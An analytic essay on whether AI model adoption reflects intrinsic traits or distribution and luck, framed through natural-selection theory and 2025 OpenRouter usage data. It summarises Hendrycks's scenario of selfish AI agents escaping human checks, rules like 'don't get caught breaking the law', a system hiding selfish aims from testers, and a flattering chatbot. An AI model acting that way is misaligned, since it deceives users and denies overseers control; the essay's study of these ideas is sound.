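# Why some AI models succeed: their own traits, or distribution, network effects and luck

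## Natural selection and the question about AI models

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data. The best-known kind, the large language model, answers questions and writes text and code. A few companies develop the most capable models and sell access to them, and other developers publish models that anyone can download. Some models have far more users than others, and test scores alone do not predict which ones. Through 2024 and 2025, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude scored close together on public tests of ability, yet ChatGPT had many times as many users.

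Some AI models may succeed more than others because of intrinsic traits, such as their abilities, style, speed at a given cost or readiness to refuse requests. Tests measure only some of these traits. Extrinsic factors, which lie outside the model, could also explain the difference. For instance, ChatGPT reached the public several months before Claude. Philosophers of biology ask a similar question about organisms, because natural selection occurs only when the individuals that reproduce most do so thanks to their own traits. Some writers on AI now argue that AI systems also evolve by natural selection, and they make alarming forecasts on that basis. How credible those forecasts are depends partly on why some models succeed.

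### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the most widely cited short statement of what natural selection requires. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes the 1985 version in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. It has three conditions: members of a population must vary in their traits (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring (differential fitness). Lewontin does not mention genes in the statement, and writers have applied it to ideas, firms and products.

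Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, carries it over to AI. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, finds all three conditions easy to meet:

- Variation exists because different buyers want different things. A company will adapt a general model to its own customers, and an army will want something else again.
- Heredity, which he calls retention, exists because developers usually make a new model by modifying an old one. Even when they train one from scratch they reuse the architectures, datasets and training methods that worked before. Resemblance is enough; the new model need not be a copy.
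- Differential fitness exists because people will copy, imitate or deploy a more accurate or efficient system more often than a worse one. Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness simply as its degree of propagation.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that Lewontin's conditions pick out something important, but he thinks they are too weak in several ways. One problem is that all three can hold while nothing changes. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change on which Hendrycks also relies, shows how:

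ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Z is a trait, say a model's size, and ΔZ̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. The quantity w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference in Z between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's w.

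Godfrey-Smith's textbook gives a small example with organisms, and a similar one works for models. Suppose there are two large models (Z = 2) and two small ones (Z = 1). One large model has two large successors and the other has one small successor. One small model has one small successor and the other has none. The large models had more successors, so the covariance is +0.25. One large model's successor was small, so the inheritance term is −0.25. The two terms cancel, and the new generation again has two large models and two small ones, even though variation, heredity and fitness differences were all present.

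A second problem, more directly relevant to AI, is that the covariance in that example would still be +0.25 if the large models had gained their extra successors by luck, or because their maker had a contract with a phone company. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which individuals with more of some trait have more offspring purely by accident. The trait is heritable, so its average rises, and the case counts as natural selection under Lewontin's wording. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires that differences in the trait help cause the differences in reproduction. He concedes that this test is coarse, since it only separates traits that play some causal part from traits that play none.

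### Paradigm and marginal populations

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith replaced the yes-or-no test with matters of degree. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and he places such populations in an abstract space according to how they score on several features. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of the book, list five:

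- Fidelity of heredity (H) is the degree to which offspring resemble their parents.
- Abundance of variation (V) is the supply of differences on which selection can act.
- Competition (α) is the degree to which one individual's reproductive success lowers the prospects of the others.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C) is the degree to which a small change in traits brings only a small change in fitness.
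- S is the degree to which differences in reproductive success depend on the individuals' intrinsic traits.

A paradigm Darwinian population scores high on all of these parameters. A marginal one meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but scores low on one or more of them. Kim Sterelny, who reviewed the book, reads it as also recognising a middle grade of clear but minimal cases. The scheme doesn't require sharp lines between these grades.

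The difference matters because biologists expect only paradigm populations to build complex adaptations such as eyes. A complex organ develops through many small improvements, each of which has to last long enough for another to build on it. If heredity is too unreliable, copying mistakes destroy improvements faster than they accumulate. On a rugged landscape, a slight change can be disastrous, so the population gets stuck on a mediocre design. When S is low, being better no longer leads to more offspring, so the population drifts, meaning it changes for reasons unrelated to intrinsic traits.

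Sterelny gives the cells of a worker ant as an example of a population that meets Lewontin's conditions but will never produce anything new of much consequence. The cells vary and divide, daughter cells resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how often a cell divides. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* attributes the same judgement about the cells of bodies in general to Germain. A population's place in the space can also change. When single cells joined into many-celled organisms, their descendants lost much of their capacity for independent evolution, a shift Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing. A population's present place is therefore poor evidence of where it will be later.

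Reviewers have accepted the scheme more readily than its details. Matthewson, in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, defends competition for reproduction as a core attribute of paradigm cases but argues that the account still lacks an element. Sterelny raises a harder objection, that powerful selection sometimes acts on things that make poor Darwinian individuals. Bullhorn acacias, for example, grow structures that house and feed ants, and the ants guard the tree against animals that eat it. This elaborate adaptation spans two lineages, and an ant-and-acacia partnership is at best an odd sort of individual. On this view, calling a population marginal does not prove that selection in it is weak, so one also has to say which feature is low and what follows from that.

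### The dispute over selfish AI

Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By selfish he means behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. If both claims are right, the most influential AI systems of the future will put their own spread ahead of human interests, even if some developers build benign ones.

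Hendrycks bases his argument on competition. He imagines companies giving AI agents ever broader goals because their rivals are doing so. In his scenario, managers stop checking the agents after months without an error, to save time. Companies also choose how tightly to constrain their agents. He expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to earn more and spread further than one with the rule "don't break the law", because it has more options. Once AI systems design other AI systems, humans lose influence over each new generation, and generations can pass quickly. He allows that unprecedented economic and global coordination could interrupt this process.

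Much of this is conjecture, and Hendrycks labels his two scenarios as fictional. His real example from technology is the web browser. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by making some websites depend on it and by preventing users from removing it. The browser still became slow, insecure and incompatible with newer sites, and people switched to others, mainly Google's Chrome. This history fits Lewontin's conditions well enough, but it gives less support to the claim about selfishness, since by Hendrycks's account users moved to the browser that served them better.

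The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answered him in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this justifies the forecast, because the same conditions cover cases as different as wolves and lapdogs. They use Godfrey-Smith's space to ask how Darwinian the evolution of AI would be, and they find several departures from the paradigm case. Developers borrow freely from one another, especially where they publish their models openly, so the lines of descent tangle instead of branching like a family tree. New designs can also arrive in large leaps.

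The difference from natural selection they weigh most heavily is that intelligent agents direct AI development. Engineers can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do, and people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Domesticated animals are a better comparison, because humans control their reproduction. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience and killed or refused to breed the aggressive ones. This process involved variation, heredity and differential reproduction, but it produced the opposite of selfishness.

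Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He establishes it in Lewontin's broad sense, then predicts the traits that blind, unguided selection tends to produce. Hendrycks had defended neglecting the distinction between natural and artificial selection by saying that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Godfrey-Smith says much the same in his 2007 article. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction matters little to the theory, but they point out that anyone predicting which traits will spread has to know who is selecting, and for what.

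One objection is that markets don't select as carefully as breeders do, so competition can produce a dangerous product even if nobody wants one. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer over decades of commercial and national rivalry because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either, since it has far more uses and its makers understand its inner workings less well. They also consider whether a capable system might hide selfish aims to pass its selectors' tests. They answer that such a system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This answers one argument for Hendrycks's conclusion but, as they say themselves, doesn't rule out a system acquiring bad aims in some other way.

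Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on people controlling how AI systems reproduce. They would expect roughly what Hendrycks expects if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Domesticated systems could also be dangerous, since an army could breed lethal ones on purpose, just as people have bred vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich describe AI reproduction as fully under human control, but they made that judgement when GPT-4 was the standard example, and their argument weakens as people hand over more of the work of building and choosing models.

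Boudry and Friederich list the dependence of fitness on intrinsic features (S) among Godfrey-Smith's dimensions and describe it as the extent to which success is not accidental. They do not say how AI models score on it. Their case does not depend directly on the answer, because intelligent agents can direct selection whether S is high or low. A breeder who keeps the gentlest puppies is directing selection, and S is high because gentleness is the puppy's own trait. A model that spreads because it comes installed on a popular phone also owes its spread to deliberate human decisions, but those decisions may have had little to do with the model's own traits, in which case S is low.

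Both sides assume that S is high without defending the assumption. Hendrycks's argument requires that agents with looser constraints spread because their constraints are looser. Boudry and Friederich's argument requires that customers' preference for safe products shape the models themselves. They quote with approval the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with even a slight edge in serving people to multiply and take over. If advertising and distribution decide which models spread, both pressures are weak. A review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates low S with a similar case, a tune or book that succeeds because of its publisher's reach.

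### What counts as success

To score AI models on S, one has to decide what counts as their reproductive success. Biologists usually count offspring. For AI models there are at least five possible measures, and they can rank the same models differently.

The number of users is the most familiar measure, but it gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week as to a programmer who works with a model all day. Counting tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, measures the volume of work instead, and one company's automated software can use more tokens than a great many people typing. Revenue weights that work by its price, so a cheap or free model can be very popular and still look like a failure. The number of copies downloaded is a sensible measure for a model that its developer has published, but not for one that runs only on its maker's own machines, and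 many people download a model without using it much.

An AI model's closest equivalent to offspring is its successors, which include the next version in the same model family (the models one developer releases under one name), the variants that other people adapt from it, and perhaps rivals that imitate it. The number of successors a model has does not always match how widely it is used. A developer may abandon the design of a heavily used model, and many other models may adopt the architecture of one with few users. When wide use does lead to successors, it is usually through money and imitation. Hendrycks observes that a supplier keeps improving a product that sells well, and that competitors copy it.

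Even a count of successors leaves out speed. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 article describes two types of organism that each split into two, one of them in half the time. Every individual has the same number of offspring, but the faster type takes over. If one model family doubled its number of variants every six months and another every year, then after two years a single founder would have sixteen descendants in the first family and four in the second. Godfrey-Smith therefore defines selection by rates of reproduction and excludes differences in mere survival. By that standard, a model that people use for years but no one builds on has persisted without reproducing. Daniel Dennett, another of the book's reviewers, thinks Godfrey-Smith undervalues persistence, because it can support the growth of new features before anything reproduces in the full sense. Users, tokens and revenue are closer to measures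 of persistence and growth than of reproduction. They affect what later models are like only to the extent that they influence which designs developers carry forward.

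## What it means for success to depend on intrinsic traits

One model can have ten times the users, tokens or revenue of another. S describes how much of that gap depends on the models' intrinsic traits, whatever its size. In *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection*, Bourrat (2015) explains Godfrey-Smith's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. An intrinsic property would stay the same whatever other objects existed and however they were arranged. An organism's chemical composition is intrinsic, whereas its location and being someone's cousin are extrinsic. The intrinsic core of a language model is its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to an input, while its place on a phone's home screen is extrinsic.

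### The twins and the body cells

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the standard example in 1959. Two identical twins live in the same surroundings. One is killed by a bomb or a falling tree (often lightning in later versions) and dies childless, while the other survives and has children. The twins have the same genes and bodies, so those traits can't explain why only one has descendants. Richard Burian, in a 2010 review of Godfrey-Smith's book, presents S as a way to separate such accidental success from success that comes from an organism's own features. If most reproductive differences in a population arose this way, its S would be close to zero.

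Luck plays little part in the example of the body's cells. A few cells in an animal, the germ line, give rise to eggs or sperm and so can have descendants in the next animal. Skin and liver cells may divide many times, but their descendants die with the body. Dennett and colleagues report Godfrey-Smith's explanation that germ-line cells owe their advantage to location, so the cells of a body form a population with low S. Embryos position cells in an orderly way, generation after generation. A model that comes with every new phone under a five-year contract resembles a germ-line cell more than a lucky twin. Its success is predictable, but almost any other model in the same position would also succeed.

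Biologists usually explain drift by chance. They assign each type of organism an expected number of offspring and call any departure from it sampling error, as when ten tosses of a fair coin produce seven heads. Godfrey-Smith wanted to avoid expected numbers because philosophers disagree about what the underlying probabilities are. As Bourrat presents his account, change is due to drift when extrinsic differences cause the differences in reproduction. The twin's death by lightning therefore counts as drift even if the lightning followed strict physical laws. Drift comes in degrees because S does. For this reason, Burian reports, Godfrey-Smith argues that it is a mistake to treat drift and selection as opposing forces.

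Bourrat restates the distinction in terms of what would have happened otherwise. The cause of a difference in numbers of offspring was extrinsic if different circumstances would have changed those numbers, and intrinsic if different organisms would have changed them whatever the circumstances. The same test works for AI models. Suppose two developers secretly exchanged their models, while each app kept its name, price and place on people's phones. The difference in use was extrinsic if users stayed with the apps, and intrinsic if they moved to the app that now held their old model.

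This account also explains why drift is stronger in small populations. Suppose each model has an even chance of getting a bundling deal. With a thousand fast models and a thousand slow ones, about half of each group would get a deal, so the deals would barely affect a comparison between the groups. With two fast models and two slow ones, one group would get more deals than the other five times out of eight. Only a handful of general-purpose chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so differences in their circumstances may not average out.

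### Shared and unequal environments

A model's success can depend heavily on the market in two different ways, and only one of them lowers S. People sometimes miss this difference when they argue that such success can't be due to the model's own traits.

In *Fitness and the Twins*, Sober (2019) refers to Henry Kettlewell's study of moths and supposes that 30% of the pale young moths on dark trees survive long enough to reproduce. Dark moths do better there because birds spot pale moths easily on dark bark. This advantage depends entirely on the trees and would be reversed on pale bark. S is still high, because all the moths face the same trees and differ only in their own traits. Now suppose that half of the pale moths live on pale trees. They will outlive the other pale moths because of where they live, so S falls.

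A model that writes good code succeeds because millions of programmers want help, and it would have had no users in 1950. This dependence on demand doesn't lower S as long as rival models can reach the same programmers. S falls when rivals face different conditions, for example when one government blocks a model that its neighbours allow, or when an employer's software contract includes one model and excludes the rest. S doesn't fall when users choose models deliberately, just as it doesn't fall when a breeder chooses gentle puppies.

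If pale moths chose pale trees because of an inborn preference, their better location would follow from their own traits. Under Bourrat's version of the account, the result would not count as drift, because an extrinsic difference produces drift only if it does not depend on an intrinsic one.

### Objections to the line

Bourrat accepts the distinction but argues that Godfrey-Smith's version misclassifies the case that motivated it. After the lightning strike, one twin is burnt and the other is not. Being burnt is a property of the body, as intrinsic as its chemical composition, so under that definition the twin's death is a case of selection. He also gives an example of two organisms that are equally susceptible to a disease. One catches it, burns fat to fight it off, and has fewer offspring as a result. The amount of fat is intrinsic, but the organism has less of it only because of bad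 luck.

His remedy is to count only intrinsic properties that stay fixed over a stated period and range of environments, such as having a particular gene. He counts differences in fat or burns that trace back to circumstances as drift. In a similar case among AI models, suppose two chatbots start out equally good, but one attracts a burst of publicity and its developer spends the extra revenue on training a better successor. The successor's quality is in its weights. Over the following year, that quality is a fixed trait, and any users it attracts count towards S. Over five years, it is partly a product of the early publicity. Any estimate of S for AI models therefore needs a stated period, and a longer period will tend to attribute less of a model's success to its traits and more to its history.

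Bourrat also points out that chance can operate through the organism itself. He imagines animals that choose at random how to forage, so that identical animals end up with different amounts of food. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random too. If two copies of one model were asked the same question at a public launch, one could answer well and the other embarrassingly. The model's probability of giving an embarrassing answer is intrinsic, but whether it gives one at the launch is luck.

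Another feature of Godfrey-Smith's space is the smoothness of the fitness landscape (C). When tiny differences between individuals produce huge differences in reproduction, he associates the outcome with drift, especially if S is also low. Bourrat objects that a tiny intrinsic difference is still intrinsic, and that Godfrey-Smith offers no principle for deciding which differences are too small to count. This matters for AI when a narrow lead on a public ranking brings a model most of the new customers. On Bourrat's view, which is clearer here, such a market has high S, since quality decides who wins, but low C.

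Sober's objection is more basic, because he doubts that the twins example shows what philosophers have taken it to show. Whether the twins were equally fit depends on whether they lived in the same environment, and he argues that this question has no uniquely correct answer. Their environments clearly differed if one stood on a mountain top and the other at its foot. But even twins standing shoulder to shoulder occupy slightly different spots, and perhaps have slightly different chances of being struck. Calling the dead twin unlucky doesn't help, since the survivor was lucky that the lightning missed her. Luck affects every organism, so a biologist who excluded every case involving luck would have no data left.

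Sober concludes that biologists should assign fitness to traits, which many individuals share. An organism lives only once, so estimating its individual fitness is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. If a thousand different coins are tossed once each, the proportion of heads is a good estimate of their average bias, with a standard deviation (typical error) of at most 0.016. For n coins, the limit is 1/(2√n). For 25 models that each either succeed or fail, it is 0.1, and for a single model it is 0.5, which is too large to be useful. Sober adds that biologists can sometimes estimate the fitness of a trait found in only one individual. If survival plotted against feather number forms a straight line for birds with fewer feathers and birds with more, a biologist can read off the value for a lone bird in the middle. This works for one trait at a time, but not for all of the bird's traits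 together.

On this view, it makes sense to ask whether faster models gain more users at the same price, but whether ChatGPT deserved to win is close to unanswerable. Individual AI models are easier to test than individual birds, however. Sober allows that one could estimate an organism's fitness by raising many clones of it in identical environments, which is rarely practical. Copying a model costs almost nothing. A company could offer the same model to randomly chosen users under different names, or different models under the same name, and observe what people keep using.

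Tim Lewens, another philosopher of biology, doubts that there is any principled list of the factors that contribute to fitness. If he is right, where to draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic factors depends partly on the purpose. The purpose here is to find out whether selection shapes what later models are like, which suggests a test. Suppose another company receives a copy of the weights and runs the model on its own machines under its own name. The factors that come with the copy are intrinsic, and the rest are extrinsic.

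The population also needs a boundary. Matthewson's missing element, mentioned earlier, is exchangeability, which means roughly that members could take one another's place. A model that transcribes speech and a model that writes legal contracts may differ a thousandfold in number of users, but neither could do the other's job, so the difference is not evidence about S. Estimating S requires comparing models that could serve the same people for the same purpose.

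### Hard cases among AI models

The copying test divides several familiar factors into a part that travels with the model and a part that doesn't.

| Factor | Travels with a copy | Stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Computing power needed per answer | The maker's profit margin or subsidy |
| Speed | Speed on a given chip | The number and quality of the maker's chips |
| Brand | Nothing | The name and its reputation |
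| Memory of the user | Skill at using stored notes | The notes themselves |
| Placement won on merit | The quality that won the deal | The deal and the size of its audience |

A developer can halve a model's price without changing the model, so price is not itself an intrinsic trait. Efficiency is intrinsic, though, and it makes a low price easier to sustain. If an inefficient model is free only because investors cover the losses, its low price is extrinsic.

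Brand is extrinsic to any one model, though it often begins with the intrinsic quality of an earlier model in the same family. People may try a new release because they liked the last one, so even a weak release can benefit from the family's reputation for a while, much as a weak animal can benefit from a territory inherited from a strong parent.

A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and unfinished projects is more useful to that person than an equally capable rival. It accumulates these memories through use, so two copies of the same model will hold different ones after a year with different people. The memories are therefore extrinsic, but the benefit a model gets from them also depends on how well it uses them, which is an intrinsic trait.

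The hardest case is a placement deal that a model won on quality. A phone maker might test five models and install the best one, and Apple's choice of an outside model may have been partly a deal of this kind. *Fitness as a Function*, another paper that uses the twins, counts causes as accidents if they are random with respect to the genetic differences under selection. By that standard the placement is not an accident, because quality caused it. It would be an accident if the phone maker had chosen the model because it already owned shares in the supplier. Real deals probably mix both kinds of reason. Even a deal decided on quality can give a model that is slightly better than the runner-up hundreds of millions of potential users, and the size of that reward comes from the phone's popularity.

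High S doesn't imply that users benefit. Suppose a chatbot flatters people and praises their bad plans, and they come back more often because of it. A copy of the model's weights would flatter people too, so flattery is an intrinsic trait, and the users it attracts count towards S as much as those attracted by accurate answers. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore requires both high S and customers who notice what harms them.

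### A way to measure S

Godfrey-Smith defines S in words. Burian describes Godfrey-Smith's measures of such features as crude, placing a population qualitatively, with some indication of how to make them quantitative in suitable cases. For AI models, a suitable tool already exists in the logit model, which economists use to study how people choose among competing products.

The logit model measures relative success, so a chatbot that doubles its users while the whole market triples has become less successful by that measure. Evolutionary theory also treats success as relative. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, holds that all measures of fitness ultimately come from relative comparison, and Bourrat likewise thinks that an individual's fitness makes sense only in comparison with another's.

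Suppose each user scores every available model and picks the one with the highest score. The score has three parts. The trait term q is the appeal that comes from the model's own properties. The distribution term d covers everything extrinsic, including brand, placement and subsidy. The last part is personal taste, which varies from user to user. If tastes follow a certain bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, model i's share of users is

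share_i = exp(q_i + d_i) / Σ_j exp(q_j + d_j)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the models on offer. Dividing one model's share by another's removes the sum, and taking logarithms leaves a simple addition:

ln(share_i / share_j) = (q_i − q_j) + (d_i − d_j)

Adding one unit to either term multiplies a model's share relative to a rival's by about 2.7. The four models below are invented for illustration.

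| Model | Trait term q | Distribution term d | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.87 | 62% |
| B | +0.5 | −0.87 | 11% |
| C | −0.5 | +0.87 | 23% |
| D | −0.5 | −0.87 | 4% |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much each term contributes to the spread. The trait terms have a variance of 0.25 and the distribution terms 0.75 (0.87 is rounded). The good models have the same mix of placements as the weak ones, so the two terms are unrelated and their variances add. The log shares therefore have a variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and traits explain 25% of it.

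Selection can still be strong with a trait share of 25%. The good models A and B together have 73% of the users, because the good and bad placements cancel out between the two pairs. In a smaller market they might not. If only B and C existed, the weaker model, C, would take 68% of the users. So when there are few models and the trait share is low, the better designs can easily lose.

### When good models also have good distribution

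In practice the two terms are unlikely to be unrelated. Rich developers can afford both better training and wider advertising, and partners prefer to install good models. The covariance of q and d then enters the sum twice:

Var(ln share) = Var(q) + Var(d) + 2 Cov(q, d)

If the variances stay at 0.25 for traits and 0.75 for distribution, and the covariance is 0.2, the total rises to 0.25 + 0.75 + 2(0.2) = 1.4. Traits explain 0.25 / 1.4, or 18%, if distribution gets all the credit for the overlap of 0.4. They explain 0.65 / 1.4, or 46%, if traits get all of it, and 32% if the two split it equally. Data on users alone can't settle which figure is right, because all three describe the same market. The choice depends on why the overlap exists. The higher figure is fairer where quality won the placements, as with the phone maker that tested five models, and the lower figure is fairer where money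 bought them.

The overlap can also be negative, for instance if large companies bundle mediocre models with popular software. With a covariance of −0.2, the total is only 0.6, and the variance of the distribution terms is 125% of it. Percentages then no longer make sense, so it's better to report the three quantities separately.

The same ambiguity affects the Price equation, introduced earlier, whose first term is the covariance between relative fitness w and a trait Z. If users stand in for successors, w is a model's number of users divided by the average number, and Z is the trait term q. In the table above, Cov(w, q) is 0.23. Since the average quality across models is zero, this is also the average quality of the models users chose, counted once per user.

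On the logarithmic scale this covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(ln share, q) = Var(q) + Cov(q, d)

With an overlap of 0.2, the result is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. The 0.25 comes from users' response to quality, and the 0.2 comes from better models also having better distribution. The Price equation adds the two together. Under Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement, the two are separate, and the 0.2 counts toward the trait only if quality caused the distribution.

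### What distorts the estimate

Anyone applying this model has to measure q separately from adoption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* shows why with an example from biology. Suppose biologists expect two populations to leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the next generation comes out at 5 to 5. Either drift changed the result or the expected ratio was wrong. Earlier counts can't show which, because drift may have produced the earlier 7 to 3 as well. Biologists have to examine how well the organisms' traits suit their surroundings. Likewise, a chatbot's past market share is no evidence of its quality when market share is the thing to explain. Test scores help, and so do comparisons in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them.

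Tests miss some of what users care about, such as tone or the willingness to answer an awkward question. Suppose that in the first example the tests capture traits that contribute 0.10 of variance and miss unrelated traits that contribute 0.15. An analyst who attributes everything unexplained to distribution will report that traits explain 10%, when the correct figure is 25%. The effect of brand is especially likely to be overstated, because a user who has noticed a real difference that the tests miss may seem loyal to the brand.

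Noise in the scores has a similar effect. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may have too few questions, or include some that certain models saw in training. If random error has the same variance as true quality, 0.25, a straight-line fit of log share on test scores explains 12.5% of the variance in log share in the first example, half of what true quality explains.

Comparing only models of similar ability lowers the estimate too. If the variance of q among the leading models is 0.05 while distribution still varies by 0.75, traits explain about 6%. That figure applies only to differences among leading models. Quality may matter far more in explaining why the leaders as a group have more users than thousands of weaker models. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude in 2024 and 2025 is a difference among leading models, since their scores were already close.

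Errors can also overstate the role of traits. Suppose an analyst studying the market where the covariance is 0.2 has good test scores but no data on distribution. Fitting log share to test scores alone would seem to explain 58% of the variance, more than even the generous 46%, because models with high scores also tend to have good distribution. A strong correlation between ability and adoption is therefore weak evidence of high S until someone also measures distribution.

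The logit model also simplifies the market by assuming that each user picks one model, whereas many people use several at once. It assumes that a new entrant takes users from all its rivals in proportion to their shares, although a new coding model would probably take most of its users from other coding models. And it treats quality as equally important to everyone. Programmers who compare several models every week may respond sharply to a small improvement, while people who use whatever came with their phone may not notice a large one. S could therefore be high in the first group and low in the second, and a single figure would be inaccurate for both.

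## How much of adoption model quality explains

If traits decide which models people use, a better model should gain users soon after its release and lose them when something better arrives. This is roughly what happened in 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through a single connection and pay by the token. Early in the year, after Anthropic released new versions of Claude, its models handled up to half of the platform's tokens. Google then took the lead with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, reaching just over 40%. In late August xAI released a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which also held first place for a time.

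These figures come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of how businesses buy access to models. They collected daily token counts for each model from January 2025 onward from OpenRouter's public usage pages, including archived ones. They also used records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, of each firm's use of each model between July 2023 and June 2025. They measured quality with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. The index covers only 49% of the models on OpenRouter, but those models handle 87% of the tokens.

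The data have limits. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens. The Azure records come from more established firms, but almost all the widely used models there were OpenAI's. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft and a third works partly for Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a revised version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 that draws on OpenRouter and repeats the main findings on prices and turnover.

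### Leaders that last a few months

In December 2025, the ten most used models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none had been released yet in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the leaders early in the year but had a negligible share by the end. Among programmers, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time right after the new version's release.

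Part of this turnover is a company replacing its own product, which is weak evidence about competition between rivals. The leading company also changed at least twice in 2025, which is better evidence. Those changes rule out strong lock-in on this platform, but they don't show that quality caused every rise. xAI made deals with coding apps to promote Grok Code Fast 1 and subsidised its price, and users of one popular app, Roo Code, got it free. Free access and a place in the app are not traits of the model itself. Demirer and colleagues also found that the other leading models kept growing at their earlier pace, so Grok gained its share mainly by adding new use.

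The study compared use in the 20 days before and after each release. The preferred design was to give some users access to a new model at random and withhold it from others. Without that random assignment, the estimated effect of a new model includes the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks, such as a large customer joining the platform.

Open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, rose just as fast. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they had more detailed records than outsiders and a reason to present the market as lively. In late 2024, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled over half of all open-model tokens. A year later, no open model handled more than 25%. Models from the Chinese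 company MiniMax went from no use to substantial use in a single quarter. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that developers lose little by switching and are eager to experiment.

### What different users pay for

Buyers also responded to quality by upgrading, spending most of their savings from falling prices on better models. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. If buyers had wanted only a fixed level of ability, their average price per token would have fallen sharply too. It stayed close to one dollar per million input tokens through 2025, while the token-weighted median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

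They did not all want the best, however. The top score available in December 2025 was above 0.7, yet 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Demirer and colleagues broke the figures down by type of work:

| Type of work | Average score of the models used |
|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.32 |

People who used models for role-play, such as interactive fiction or playing opposite a game character, also chose much weaker models than programmers did. Traits may still matter to them as much, because Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play through looser content filters, and a model's readiness to refuse requests is an intrinsic trait. They put role-play at about half of all open-model tokens. Between May and late 2025, the share of role-play tokens that went to closed models, which customers can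 reach only through their makers or licensed partners, fell from about 70% to 42%, while the share that went to open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%.

Programmers made the opposite choice. For most of the period, Anthropic received more than 60% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on programming, although its models were among the more expensive. This figure excludes xAI, which was giving its model away. A single score can therefore predict use poorly even if a model's traits matter a great deal within each type of work.

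People don't always pay more for work that seems to have higher stakes. Users working on search-engine optimisation (getting websites to rank higher in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens. Users with legal questions paid $0.16, slightly less than those who wanted translations. A few large apps may set the average in the smaller categories, and if so, the legal figure reflects those apps' budgets more than lawyers' needs.

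### Users who stay

Token counts don't show whether the same people keep using a model. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and counted how many returned. Most left quickly. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, and people who started later left sooner. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had one loyal group, the people who started in July 2024, the month it launched.

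The Cinderella glass slipper effect is a proposed explanation for why some developers stay with one AI model. Under this explanation, when a new model is the first that can do a task, the developers who had been waiting for that ability build their products around the model and then have little reason to switch. People who arrive later find several models that can do the job, so they switch between them.

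If this is right, loyalty depends both on a model's ability to do a task and on being first to do it. A copy of Claude 4 Sonnet released a year later would have had the same ability but probably no loyal group. Under the copying test from the previous section, the effect is due partly to the model's traits and partly to its timing, and no regression on test scores would separate the two.

The evidence that early users stay longer is stronger than the evidence that they stay because the model fits their task. Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the text of the requests, so they inferred the fit from the loyalty it is supposed to explain. First-month users may also differ from later ones. They may, for instance, run established products and so would stay longer with any model they adopted. Comparing early and late users with the same kind of work and similar spending would help settle this.

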